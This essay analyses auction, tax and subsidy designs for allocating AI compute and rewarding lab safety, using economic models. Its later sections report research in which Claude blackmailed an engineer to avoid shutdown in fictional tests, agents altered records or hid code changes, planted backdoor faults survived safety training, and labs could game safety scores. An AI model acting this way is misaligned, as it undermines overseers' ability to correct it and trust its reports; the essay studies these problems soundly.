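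Known differences between the labs have the opposite effect. In the earlier example with values of $100 billion and $60 billion, the stronger lab can win an ordinary auction by paying $60 billion. If both labs must pay their bids, the expected total is $48 billion. The stronger lab expects the same $40 billion profit under either rule. The seller expects $12 billion less because the weaker lab, which values the compute at $40 billion less, wins it 30% of the time.

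The way costs rise with output can outweigh this. If the best safety researchers are scarce, each further piece of safety work costs more than the last. Vartiainen considers two equal bidders whose costs rise with the square of what they produce. Compared with charging only the winner, charging both yields a third more total output at the same average cost, because two moderate efforts cost less than one very large one. But the winner's own output is a fifth lower on average.

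A risk-averse lab bids more than a risk-neutral one when only the winner pays, because a higher bid reduces the chance of losing the compute. When losers also pay, a higher bid increases what the lab loses if it is outbid, so risk aversion may not raise the seller's revenue.

All these comparisons assume that the labs take part. Krishna and Morgan suspect that one reason sellers rarely use all-pay rules is that bidders would rather stay away. A lab that can rent chips from another supplier has even less reason to join an auction that charges it for losing. Evidence from fundraising also suggests some caution about the theory. For *Bidding to give in the field*, Onderstal, Schram and Soetevent (2013) approached about 4,500 households door to door and offered them an all-pay auction, a lottery or a simple chance to donate. The all-pay auction had done best in theory and in the laboratory, but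 it didn't raise the most per household.

### What a high bid reveals

A money bid shows at most how much a lab values the compute. Under the all-pay rule with secret values, a seller who receives $1.5 billion from a lab in the example can work out that the lab values access at $6 billion. The seller can't tell from the bid whether the lab will use the compute safely.

Awarding compute to the highest bidder may even favour careless labs. Suppose a careful lab would use a fifth of the compute for safety tests and earn $8 billion from the rest. A careless lab would use all of it for its products, earn $10 billion and cause $5 billion of expected harm to the public. The careless lab can outbid the careful one because it doesn't pay for the harm. After subtracting that harm, society gains $5 billion if the careless lab wins, compared with $8 billion if the careful lab does. Charging losers wouldn't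 help, since the auction favours the lab with more to gain whether or not losers pay.

A lab may also bid to keep the compute away from a rival. In *Strategic nonparticipation*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) show that a bidder will also pay to avoid the harm it expects if someone else wins. If a lab would earn $4 billion from the compute and lose $5 billion if its rival got it, it will pay up to $9 billion. It can outbid a lab that would earn $7 billion and isn't worried about rivals.

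In extreme cases, the seller does best not to sell. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) gives the example of Ukraine, which inherited a large nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia didn't want the weapons for themselves, but they gave Ukraine aid and debt relief when it agreed to surrender the arsenal. A seller of compute could be in a similar position. If the best buyer would gain $4 billion and each of two rivals would lose $3 billion, the rivals would together pay up to $6 billion to prevent the sale. The payments would show how much the labs fear one another, but not how dangerous the buyer is to the public.

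If the labs know each other's values, all-pay bids are even less informative, because the labs choose them at random. Among identical labs, chance alone determines which one bids highest. A seller would also find it hard to tell from the bids whether the labs know each other's values or the values are secret. If they are secret, every bid reveals the bidder's value exactly.

Safety bids give more useful information, but they combine a lab's skill at safety with the value it places on compute. In the model of Chawla and colleagues, a contestant's output is its effort multiplied by its skill. Suppose one lab values access at $12 billion and gets one unit of safety from each dollar, while another values access at $6 billion and gets two. Both can afford the same amount of safety, so they make the same bid. A high bid may therefore come from a lab that is good at safety or from one that badly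 wants more compute, but in both cases the lab has done the safety work.

### Bidding with money and safety together

A scoring auction lets the seller ask for both money and safety measures. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) studies government purchases in which firms offer a price and a quality, and a published rule turns each offer into a score. A seller of compute could score each lab's bid by adding the money it offers to a value for the safety measures it promises.

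Suppose the seller awards points for safety measures and counts each point as $1 billion. A fast lab values access at $10 billion and can earn two points by spending $1 billion. A careful lab values access at $8 billion and can earn six points by spending $2 billion. If the seller considers only money, the fast lab wins by paying slightly over $8 billion, and the seller gets no safety measures. If the seller adds safety points to the money, the fast lab can bid up to $9 billion and two points, for a score of 11. The careful lab can beat that with slightly over $5 billion and six points. The seller then receives about $3 billion less but gets six points of safety measures.

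Che finds that a buyer who can commit to a rule in advance should reward quality by less than it is worth to the buyer. Rewarding it in full would leave large profits to the firms that produce quality cheaply, and a smaller reward makes them compete harder on price. A public seller that cares more about safety than about income has less reason to reduce the reward.

Asker and Cantillon (2010) find that scoring auctions do better than bargaining and often come close to the best possible mechanism. In their model, the buyer can write quality into a contract, as US highway authorities do for road repairs. An inspector can check whether a road has reopened on time, but nobody can yet measure the safety of a frontier model that directly. The seller might have to score things it can count, such as hours of testing or the share of compute a lab reserves for safety research. Labs would then compete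 on these measures whether or not doing so made the model safer.

An ordinary scoring auction also places no obligations on the losers. In the example, the fast lab doesn't get the compute and does no extra safety work, but it can still release a model trained on its existing chips.

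## Would a different price of compute make labs safer?

An auction decides who gets one block of compute, while a tax or subsidy changes the price of all the compute labs use. That price affects both how capable their models become and how much safety work they do. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, conclude that whether the price should go up or down depends on how much harder it gets to make a model safe as it becomes more capable.

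### One input with two uses

In their model, each lab buys compute at a price r and splits it between safety and performance, meaning how capable its model is. Labs pay for all of it whether or not they win. A lab that uses x units of compute for performance and y units for safety gets

p = B × x^β and s = A × y^α / p^θ.

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the lab doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster. A and B measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work.

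The exponents are elasticities, which measure the percentage effect of a 1% change. If β is 0.5, using 1% more compute for performance raises performance by about 0.5%. α measures how much the odds of safety rise with safety compute, and θ measures how much those odds fall as performance rises. If θ is zero, a very capable model is as easy to make safe as a weak one. θ could be negative for products like self-driving cars, if customers count them as good only when they are safe.

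A lab's chance of winning is its share of the labs' total performance. For equally productive labs, this is Tullock's rule with R equal to β, so a lab's bid is what it spends on performance, and luck has a large effect on who wins. The winner gets the prize only if no disaster happens, and a disaster may also cause a further loss for every lab. In the main version of the model any lab can cause a disaster, and in another version only the winner can.

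### When expensive compute makes labs safer

Suppose the price of compute doubles for two identical labs. If the odds of safety stayed the same, each lab would want to spend as many dollars as before on each use, because a 1% increase in compute has the same percentage effect however much the lab already has. It would therefore buy half as much compute for both. Putting the two formulas together gives

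s = (A/B^θ) × y^α × x^(−θβ).

Halving y multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(−α), and halving x multiplies them by 2^(θβ). The combined effect is 2^(θβ − α), which is greater than one only if

θ > α/β.

The labs then adjust their spending to the new odds, but this doesn't reverse the direction of the change in the cases Jensen and colleagues tested. They conclude that for identical labs, a higher price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

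If α and β are both 0.5, the cut-off is 1. Suppose θ is exactly 1, the prize is worth $100 billion, and each lab spends $9 billion on performance and $2.25 billion on safety, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster. If the price of compute doubles, both labs keep the same budgets and get half the compute. Their models perform 29% worse, which makes them easier to keep safe. This offsets the loss of safety compute, so the chance of disaster stays at 10%.

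The table applies the same equations to other values of θ. It assumes that the chance of disaster starts at 10%, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that the labs lose nothing beyond the prize if one happens.

| θ | All compute at half price | All compute at double price | Only safety compute at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 8.2% |
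| 2 | 11.5% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

Even doubling the price of compute changes the risk by at most 2.5 percentage points in these examples, and a regulator who is wrong about θ makes things worse. Lowering the price of safety compute alone reduces the risk in every row.

### Helping one lab

A government or cloud company could also charge labs different prices. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single lab can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, if a disaster harms the labs beyond losing them the prize. The other labs can then hardly compete, so the favoured lab can win without hurrying and use its cheap compute for safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. A lab that wanted a more capable model for its own sake might keep pushing for performance even with no serious rival.

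Smaller subsidies can make disaster more likely. In the table's example with θ at 2, offering one of the two labs half-price compute raises the chance of disaster from 10% to about 10.6%. Bigger discounts push it slightly above 11%, and it returns to 10% only when the discount reaches nearly 99%.

If only a modest subsidy is possible, which lab to help, if any, depends partly on θ. Jensen and colleagues model two labs, one twice as productive at performance as the other, and let one of them buy compute at half the other's price. When θ is moderately high, it is best to help the more productive lab, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on it to cut corners. When θ is very high, it is best to help neither. When θ is low and either lab can cause a disaster, helping the weaker lab is safer than helping the stronger one, because a wider gap would push the weaker lab to take more risks.

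Helping the more careful lab can also backfire. Suppose one lab believes that safety takes a lot of work and its rival believes that it takes less. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is almost effortless, it is better to subsidise the careful lab. If the rival is only somewhat less careful, subsidising the rival can be safer, because a careless lab that falls behind will give up more safety to catch up than a careful lab will. For the same reason, it is often safer to subsidise the less worried lab when the two differ in how much they think a disaster would harm them.

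Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve their equations exactly, so they found the equilibrium numerically for many combinations of values and checked that each claim held. The claims are well tested but not proven. Most of their examples have two labs, and no lab can enter or leave the race. Expensive compute might keep new competitors out, which could affect safety more than any change in how the existing labs divide their budgets.

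### Does safety get harder faster than performance grows?

Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, but it is possible to test the condition without knowing the three exponents separately. If the odds of safety stay constant, the combined formula gives

y = constant × x^(θβ/α).

The condition θ > α/β holds exactly when the exponent θβ/α is greater than one. In that case, safety compute has to grow faster than performance compute just to keep models equally safe.

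*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimates exponents of this kind. Canale reanalysed data on text classifiers trained to resist attacks, and trained open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct particular faults. In each case, Canale measured how the compute needed to reach a fixed target grew with model size, treating the performance budget as proportional to size.

| Fault to correct | Exponent | Plausible range | Safety compute needed for a model 10 times as large |
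|---|---|---|---|
| Being fooled by attacks | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4 times as much |
| Choosing false answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times as much |
| Stating risky goals, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3 times as much |
| Agreeing with whatever the user thinks | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 | 7 times as much |
| A planted fault, when the trainer knows what triggers it | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | 10 times as much |

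The whole range is below one for the first three faults, which suggests that cheaper compute would make models safer. The evidence on the other two is inconclusive. The exponents also tend to rise with model size. Using only models with at least 7 billion parameters, Canale estimates an exponent of 0.63 for false answers instead of −0.05.

Hidden faults are the biggest gap in this evidence. The planted fault survived safety training at four of the five model sizes when the trainer didn't know what triggered it, so Canale couldn't estimate an exponent. A fault like that seems more likely to cause a disaster than a wrong answer to a quiz question. Canale also shows that if the costs of correcting different faults add up, the fault with the highest exponent eventually accounts for most of the total. A single dangerous fault with an exponent above one could therefore reverse the policy advice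 for very large models. Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

Safety work may also depend less on compute than performance does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic's estimate covers a single week. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the 6% share is a poor measure of effort. If extra compute does little for safety, α is low. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, the cut-off falls from 1 to 0.2, so expensive compute would help in many more cases. But if Canale's exponent of 0.60 applied to such a lab, θ would be 0.12, and expensive compute would still do harm.

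There is slightly more agreement about β, though its values are mostly assumed. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power 0.45. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes a power of 0.5. Both figures describe the pace of research rather than the capability of the finished model, so they are only rough guides to β.

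### Taxes and subsidies that reach many labs

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres' electricity and equipment, on cloud computing and on imported or exported chips. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a federal excise tax on data centres and wants to exclude them from some existing tax breaks, according to *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (Becker, 2026). Taxes like these would raise the price of compute for all labs that build in the United States, but not for their foreign rivals. Among American labs, the effect on safety would depend on θ.

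A tax on chips may hardly change the price labs pay during a shortage. In an earlier example, chipmakers could supply only three million chips, which sold for $30,000 each. If the government charged buyers $5,000 per chip, the labs would still pay only $30,000 per chip, including the tax, so the chipmakers would have to accept $25,000. The government would raise $15 billion, but the labs would use as much compute as before. The tax would also fall on many companies outside the race. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded frontier labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

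*Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (Bramwell, 2026) also describes proposals to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A tax only on tokens sold to customers would make serving customers less profitable without raising the cost of research. A lab might then move some of its chips from serving customers to capability research, which a safety regulator wouldn't want.

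President Trump has threatened a different tax, on American companies that build data centres abroad. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside*, reports that Trump hadn't discussed the tax with his staff and gave no details. It would raise costs only for labs that planned to build or rent data centres abroad, so its effect on safety would depend on which labs those were.

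Existing tax breaks work in the opposite direction. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Some of that was unrelated to compute, but faster write-offs for equipment make data centres cheaper. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, so they benefit mainly if their suppliers pass on some of the savings. The tax breaks therefore favour Google and Meta, which build frontier models and also pay tax.

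### Subsidies and controls aimed at some labs

Public compute programmes usually lower the price of compute for chosen companies. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year to computing subsidies for companies that provide large AI models. Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar programmes. These sums are tiny compared with a frontier lab's budget, but a much larger programme that helped weaker labs catch up could increase the risk if θ is high. The paper studies how such subsidies affect consumers, not safety, and finds that they help consumers only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap.

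Export controls raise the price for labs in one country. In the example with two equal labs, doubling the price for only one lowers the chance of disaster from 10% to 9.2% if θ is 2, but raises it to 11% if θ is 0. The real effect on prices is uncertain because controls leak. Rainey notes that Nvidia chips have ended up in China despite a law against selling them there. Chinese labs are also already behind, so raising their price would widen an existing gap rather than separate two equal labs. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that a wider gap is safer if θ is high. If θ is low and any lab can cause a disaster, a wider gap could lead the weaker labs to cut corners.

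### Making only safety work cheaper

A subsidy for safety work doesn't depend on guessing θ. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for safety research. They would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety programmes. Any lab could claim the credit, so it would lower the price of safety work for all of them without making performance cheaper. But a credit against income tax would be worth nothing to OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI until they made a profit, unless the government paid it out in cash.

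A compute tax could have a similar effect if it exempted safety work. In the table's example, doubling the price of performance compute alone leaves the chance of disaster at 10% if θ is 0 and lowers it to 7.3% if θ is 2. The tax could raise the chance of disaster only if θ were negative. It could also pay for safety research, an idea Gan traces to the economist Charles Jones.

Both measures require someone to decide what counts as safety work. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, and that real safety research can also make models more capable.

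A regulator who could solve that problem might not need to change the price of compute. Gan considers a rule that moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period, and leaves capability research alone. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. These figures come from the same pessimistic scenario as Gan's model of racing labs, but here the regulator controls a single lab with no rivals that respond.

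Subsidies also cost public money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that they raise both safety investment and companies' profits. It also finds that audits and fines raise safety without public funds, but that they reduce profits and may slow AI adoption.

A discount for labs that pass a safety audit would combine the two approaches. Jensen writes in a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that simply changing prices doesn't seem "especially promising" and that such a discount is probably much better. Because each lab's price of compute would depend on whether it passed, labs would have a reason to reach the auditor's standard, but the discount would give them no reason to exceed it.

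## Would a regulator's all-pay auction make labs exceed a safety standard?

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a contest that would give labs a reason to exceed a minimum safety standard. A regulator sets the standard, compares the models that pass, and rewards the safer ones. Each lab spends its safety bid before it submits its model and can't recover the money if the model fails the standard or wins no reward, so the contest is an all-pay auction. Losing labs therefore do safety work too, just as losing bidders pay in an all-pay sale of compute.

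### The threshold and the premium

The regulator first announces a safety threshold, the minimum measured safety a model needs before a lab may deploy it. Reaching the threshold costs a lab p. The regulator rejects every model below the threshold and pairs the others at random. Labs may deploy both models in a pair, but only the safer one earns a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. About half the labs that pass therefore get the premium. Bornstein and colleagues assume that a regulator couldn't afford to reward them all.

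Each lab privately knows how much it gains from deploying its model and how much the premium is worth to it. Bornstein and colleagues scale these two values so that their sum never exceeds 1, and assume that the premium is never worth more than deployment. If 1 stands for $10 billion, a p of 0.5 means that reaching the threshold costs $5 billion.

With a threshold and no premium, no lab spends more than p, because spending more gets it the same permission as spending exactly p. A lab that spends less loses its money and can't deploy its model. If p is $5 billion, a lab that values deployment at $6 billion spends $5 billion and makes $1 billion, while a lab that values it at $4.8 billion stays out.

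This result requires labs to know exactly what score their spending will produce. Suppose $5 billion of safety work led to a pass only half the time, while $5.3 billion almost guaranteed one. A lab with $6 billion at stake would spend the extra $0.3 billion. Real labs would probably exceed a threshold somewhat for this reason even without an auction, so the model overstates the auction's advantage.

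### How much more would a lab spend?

The premium is worth v to a lab. F(v) is the probability that a randomly chosen rival values its premium at v or less, and f(v) is its density. In equilibrium, a lab's safety bid, b(v), increases with v.

As in the ordinary all-pay auction with secret values, the benefit of a slightly higher bid must equal its cost, so b′(v) = v × f(v). The difference is the starting point. A lab that doesn't care about the premium still has to spend p to deploy its model, so b(0) = p. Adding up from there gives

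b(v) = p + v F(v) − ∫ F(t) dt,

with the integral running from 0 to v.

In their simplest example, Bornstein and colleagues assume that a lab's total value is equally likely to fall anywhere between p and 1, and that the premium's share of it is equally likely to be anything from zero to a half. For v up to p/2, this gives

F(v) = 2v × ln(p)/(p − 1).

With p at 0.5, F(v) is about 2.77v. A lab with a premium value of 0.2 therefore beats a random rival about 55% of the time, and its safety bid is

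0.5 + 0.1109 − 0.0555 ≈ 0.555.

In dollars, the lab values the premium at $2 billion and spends about $5.55 billion on safety, roughly $550 million more than the threshold requires. The premium is worth $1.1 billion to it on average, so about half of that is profit. This profit also attracts labs that would stay out under a threshold alone. With the premium, the lab takes part if deployment is worth more than about $4.45 billion to it, instead of $5 billion.

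The value of deployment affects whether a lab takes part but not how much it bids, because every lab that meets the standard may deploy its model. Two labs that value the premium equally make the same safety bid, even if one expects to earn ten times as much from its model. Only a larger premium or tougher competition for it raises the bid.

### Where the 20% and 15% come from

Bornstein and colleagues checked the formula with 100,000 simulated trials in which two labs drew their values at random and bid according to the formula. The researchers then changed one lab's bid by up to 50% in either direction and found that its average profit was highest at the original bid. This is a useful check on the algebra, but it can't show whether real labs would bid this way.

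They also report that the auction raises average safety bids by up to 20% and participation by up to 15% compared with a bare threshold. Both figures are calculated from the model and depend on p; no real lab has bid in such an auction. In the uniform example, the average bid is about 19% above the threshold when p is 0.25, 12% when p is 0.5, and 10% when p is 0.75. When p is 0.5, participation rises from 31% to 39% of all labs.

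The only experiment with trained models tests the assumption that a safer model costs more. The researchers trained image classifiers to identify people's gender using FairFace, a set of face photographs. They varied how much of the training data came from a minority group and measured the gap in error rates between racial groups. The classifiers became fairer as the minority share rose from 5% to 50%, with the gap score falling from 22.55 to 9.38. But the researchers assumed that more balanced data costs more and didn't measure its price. We can also infer little from the result about what it costs to keep a frontier model from helping with a cyberattack.

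### Which labs take part?

The formula for F is flawed because Bornstein and colleagues, in their Appendix B, count every lab whose total value exceeds p, including some that would lose money by taking part. Suppose deployment is worth $4 billion to a lab and the premium $2 billion. The $6 billion total is above the $5 billion threshold, but the lab wins the premium only about half the time and would lose about $450 million on average. Under their own rule for participation, this lab stays out, as do about a fifth of the labs that F includes when p is 0.5.

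The mistake matters little in this example. If F includes only the labs that take part, a lab with a premium value of 0.2 bids about 0.552 instead of 0.555.

Random pairing causes a larger problem when there are few labs. If three labs pass, one has no partner, and its score makes no difference whether the regulator gives it the premium or withholds it. Each lab faces this situation a third of the time, so each has a third less incentive to exceed the threshold. The extra spending in the example falls from about $550 million to about $370 million. Bornstein and colleagues suggest a version that would avoid this, in which the regulator ranks all the models and bases each lab's share of the premium on its rank.

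### Would a higher threshold do as well?

A regulator that wants labs to spend $5.6 billion on safety could choose a threshold that costs $5.6 billion to reach. It could also give half the premium to every lab that passes, which would cost about as much per lab as giving the full premium to half of them. The table compares these rules in the uniform example, using the original formula for F.

| Rule | Average safety bid ($bn) | Lowest safety bid ($bn) | Share of labs taking part |
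|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn threshold | 5.0 | 5.0 | 31% |
| $5bn threshold, premium for the safer model in each pair | 5.6 | Just over 5.0 | 39% |
| $5bn threshold, half the premium for every lab that passes | 5.0 | 5.0 | 42% |
| $5.6bn threshold | 5.6 | 5.6 | 23% |
| $5.6bn threshold, half the premium for every lab that passes | 5.6 | 5.6 | 36% |

Comparing the auction with a bare $5 billion threshold combines the effects of two changes, because the auction adds both a subsidy and a competition for it. The subsidy explains the higher participation. Paying every lab that passes would attract even more labs than the auction, since they wouldn't have to spend part of the money competing for it.

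The higher threshold with a fixed payment produces the same average bid as the auction, though slightly fewer labs take part, and it removes the bids near $5 billion. I would prefer that rule if a single unsafe model could do serious harm. Lower participation isn't necessarily bad for safety, because a lab that stays out can't legally deploy its model, though it might release the model abroad.

Other models support a strict standard, with some reservations. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that a minimum standard never lowers total safety investment, but that a very strict one can drive a model's provider out of the market. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a company that builds a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use. They find that a weak standard applied only to the second company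 can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance together.

The two papers reach different conclusions about weak standards, partly because they make different assumptions about the cost of safety work and about competition between the companies that adapt the model. Neither supports leaving the original developer out of regulation. A threshold for frontier labs would at least apply to the companies that make the most important safety decisions.

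### Who pays for the premium?

Bornstein and colleagues give a $10,000 tax credit as an example of a premium, and elsewhere suggest that deploying a model might be worth $3 billion to Google. No lab would spend more than $10,000 extra to win a $10,000 credit. In the uniform example, the average lab that takes part values the premium at almost $1.9 billion, so the predicted gains require a reward far larger than that credit.

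A cash premium also changes which theory applies. The formula assumes that labs value the premium differently and keep their values secret, but a billion dollars in cash is worth about the same to every lab. The labs therefore bid as equals who know each other's values. If the premium is $1.2 billion, each lab spends the $5 billion needed to reach the threshold plus a random amount between zero and $1.2 billion. The extra spending averages $0.6 billion per lab, or $1.2 billion per pair.

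The regulator thus pays a dollar for each extra dollar of safety work, as it would if it funded the work directly. The labs make no profit from the premium on average, so the premium gives no additional lab a reason to take part, and the predicted rise in participation does not occur.

The regulator could fund the premium by charging the labs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* suggests that taxes on companies could pay for part of a safety subsidy. If each lab paid a $0.6 billion entry fee, the fees from a pair would cover its $1.2 billion premium. Each lab would spend an average of $5.6 billion on safety, pay the fee, and receive an average of $0.6 billion from the premium. Its expected cost would therefore be $5.6 billion, the same as if the regulator offered no premium and set a threshold that cost $5.6 billion to reach. The same labs would take part under either scheme, and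 average safety spending would be the same, but some labs in the auction would spend little more than $5 billion. In the model, a self-funded auction has no advantage over a higher threshold.

The premium must also make up for any loss in a lab's chance of leading in capability. For example, extra safety work might raise a lab's chance of winning the premium from even to nearly certain but delay its next model. If the delay lowered the lab's chance of winning a $90 billion prize for leading by two percentage points, it would cost the lab $1.8 billion in expected income. The safety work would add only about half the premium to the lab's expected income, so the premium would have to exceed $3.6 billion even if the work itself were free.

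### Speed or compute as a reward

Faster approval would cost the public very little money and could be worth a great deal to a lab. In an earlier example from Gan's model, arriving a month sooner was worth about $5 billion to a lab because it raised the lab's chance of winning a $300 billion prize. But the regulator would be rewarding safety with speed, so the winning lab would release its model earlier and its rivals would have a new lead to overcome.

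The argument for such a reward is that a month's head start might put the safer of two models first when it would otherwise have arrived second. But the regulator could create the same gap by making the less safe model wait an extra month. Labs would have the same reason to outbid each other on safety, and this would slow the race instead of speeding it up. However, fewer labs would want to take part, since the loser would be worse off than under a safety threshold alone.

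Extra compute raises a similar difficulty, because a lab that wins chips for building a safe model can use them to train a more capable one. The regulator could reserve the chips for safety research, but the lab might then move an equal number of its own chips from safety to capabilities. The restriction would work only if the regulator could see how the lab used all its compute, or if the prize contained more safety compute than the lab would otherwise have used.

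### Agreeing to do the minimum

Labs could keep the premium without doing the extra work if they all agreed to stop at the threshold. With the $1.2 billion cash premium, two labs that submit equally safe models would each expect $0.6 billion if the regulator breaks the tie at random. If they compete instead, they expect to spend as much on extra safety work as they receive from the premium.

When labs compete in pairs, each wins half the time, so keeping the agreement is worthwhile if a dollar in the next auction is worth at least 50 cents today, as in the earlier example of two labs that race every year. If ten labs competed for a single premium for the safest, each would win only a tenth of the time, and a dollar in the next auction would have to be worth at least 90 cents today. Pairing therefore makes collusion easier to sustain in a large group.

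Companies have made agreements of this kind. According to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit the use of a technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The three companies could have reduced emissions below the legal limit but agreed not to compete on it. The Commission's investigation covered their conduct from 2006 to 2014. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement.

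In a second case, carmakers agreed not to advertise how much of their cars could be recycled (Ford, 2025, *EU and UK fine carmakers millions over recycling cartel*). Buyers couldn't easily compare the companies, so there was less pressure to exceed the legal minimum. The cartel ran from 2002 to 2017, and Mercedes-Benz reported it.

Both cases suggest that a regulator should offer leniency to the first lab that confesses. They also show that useful cooperation can turn into collusion. The head of EU competition policy said the diesel case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong". AI labs have good reasons to share safety methods, and the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. A regulator would have to allow such meetings while preventing labs from agreeing to limit their safety efforts.

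Publishing every model's score would help customers and outside researchers, but it would also show labs whether a rival had broken an agreement. The regulator could publish only whether each model passed, though this would make its decisions harder for others to check.

### Labs that work on the score

The auction compares labs' measured safety, and Bornstein and colleagues assume that more spending always produces a better score. They also assume that the regulator tests models on the same kind of data that labs use for their own tests. An honest lab can therefore predict the regulator's result, but a less honest lab would also know what kind of data to train its model on to do well in the test.

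In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) analyse contests in which people can raise their score in two ways. Creative effort draws on their expertise and is what the organiser wants. Mechanistic effort is routine work, such as trying thousands of settings until the score improves, and AI makes it more productive. The organiser sees only the total score. They find that competition leads the weakest contestants to add only mechanistic effort, while stronger ones also add creative effort. If AI makes the routine work productive enough, everyone relies on it and the ranking no longer shows who is better.

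For example, suppose a lab can add up to 10 points to its safety score by tuning its model to the test, at $20 million a point. Further points require genuine safety work at $100 million each. A lab that wants eight more points would only tune its model, while one that wants 15 would get the last five from safety work. If better tools let labs gain 20 points by tuning, neither lab would do any safety work.

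The example also shows why a larger reward can help. It makes labs aim for higher scores, and they eventually run out of easy ways to reach them. Qiu and colleagues prove a similar result, that shifting prizes further towards top performers reduces the share of contestants who respond to competition with routine work alone. A tiny premium might therefore be worse than its size suggests, because labs could win it entirely by tuning.

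Their evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. They used a language model to count the creative and routine techniques in about 1,500 scripts that contestants had shared. Expert contestants used about 50% more creative techniques than others, but no more routine ones. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of effort, but it doesn't show that larger prizes reduce gaming. All the contests also took place in 2021 or earlier, before the latest AI tools made routine work so easy.

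### What happened when Anthropic trained on the test

A safety example comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained an older version, Claude Sonnet 4, on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well.

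The first attempt lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with a larger set of examples. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

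A regulator who used the original test would have given the model an excellent score. The lab could have earned that score without intending to deceive anyone, because training on cases that resemble a known failure is an obvious first way to try to fix it. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on these artificial dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

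The method that worked better also needed less training text. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model to give thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. With 3 million tokens of this text, the model improved as much on the test as it did with 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it did better on an audit. So gaming a test isn't always the easiest way to pass it, and spending is a poor substitute for measured safety. A regulator that ranked these two models by the amount of safety training would have put the worse one first.

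After developers had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic tested agents in other simulated settings and found some that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. A regulator would therefore need new tests for each auction and would have to keep them secret until the labs had submitted their models.

Kaggle uses a version of this precaution. During a contest, it typically scores entries on 70% of the hidden data and shows contestants the results, then ranks their final entries on the other 30%. This catches models that fit one set of answers too closely, but both sets contain the same kind of problem. The audits in Anthropic's experiments were more informative because they covered different situations.

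Some features of the proposed auction would make gaming easier. In a repeated version, labs can resubmit improved models and win further premiums. Bornstein and colleagues note that a lab would have reason to submit a model in the middle of training, since it loses nothing if it misses the premium. The lab would also learn something about the test from each score. Bornstein and colleagues suggest limiting the number of submissions or auctions, but only to restrict repeated rewards.

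The paper also suggests that labs contribute data for the regulator's evaluation. Each lab would then know part of the test in advance. The paper leaves the design of a reliable evaluation to future work, but proposes giving the regulator access to the model, backed by audits and the threat of legal action. The regulator could also withhold the premium until a different kind of audit had confirmed the result.

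### The case for comparing labs anyway

One weakness of a fixed standard is that the regulator must choose it before anyone knows how hard the next generation of models will be to make safe. Green and Stokey study this problem in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, for an employer who sees workers' output but not their effort. Output depends partly on a shock that affects all the workers, such as the weather on neighbouring farms. If there is no common shock, the best contract that pays each worker based only on their own output does better than the best tournament. If the common shock is uncertain enough, the tournament does better, because comparing the workers removes the shock's effect.

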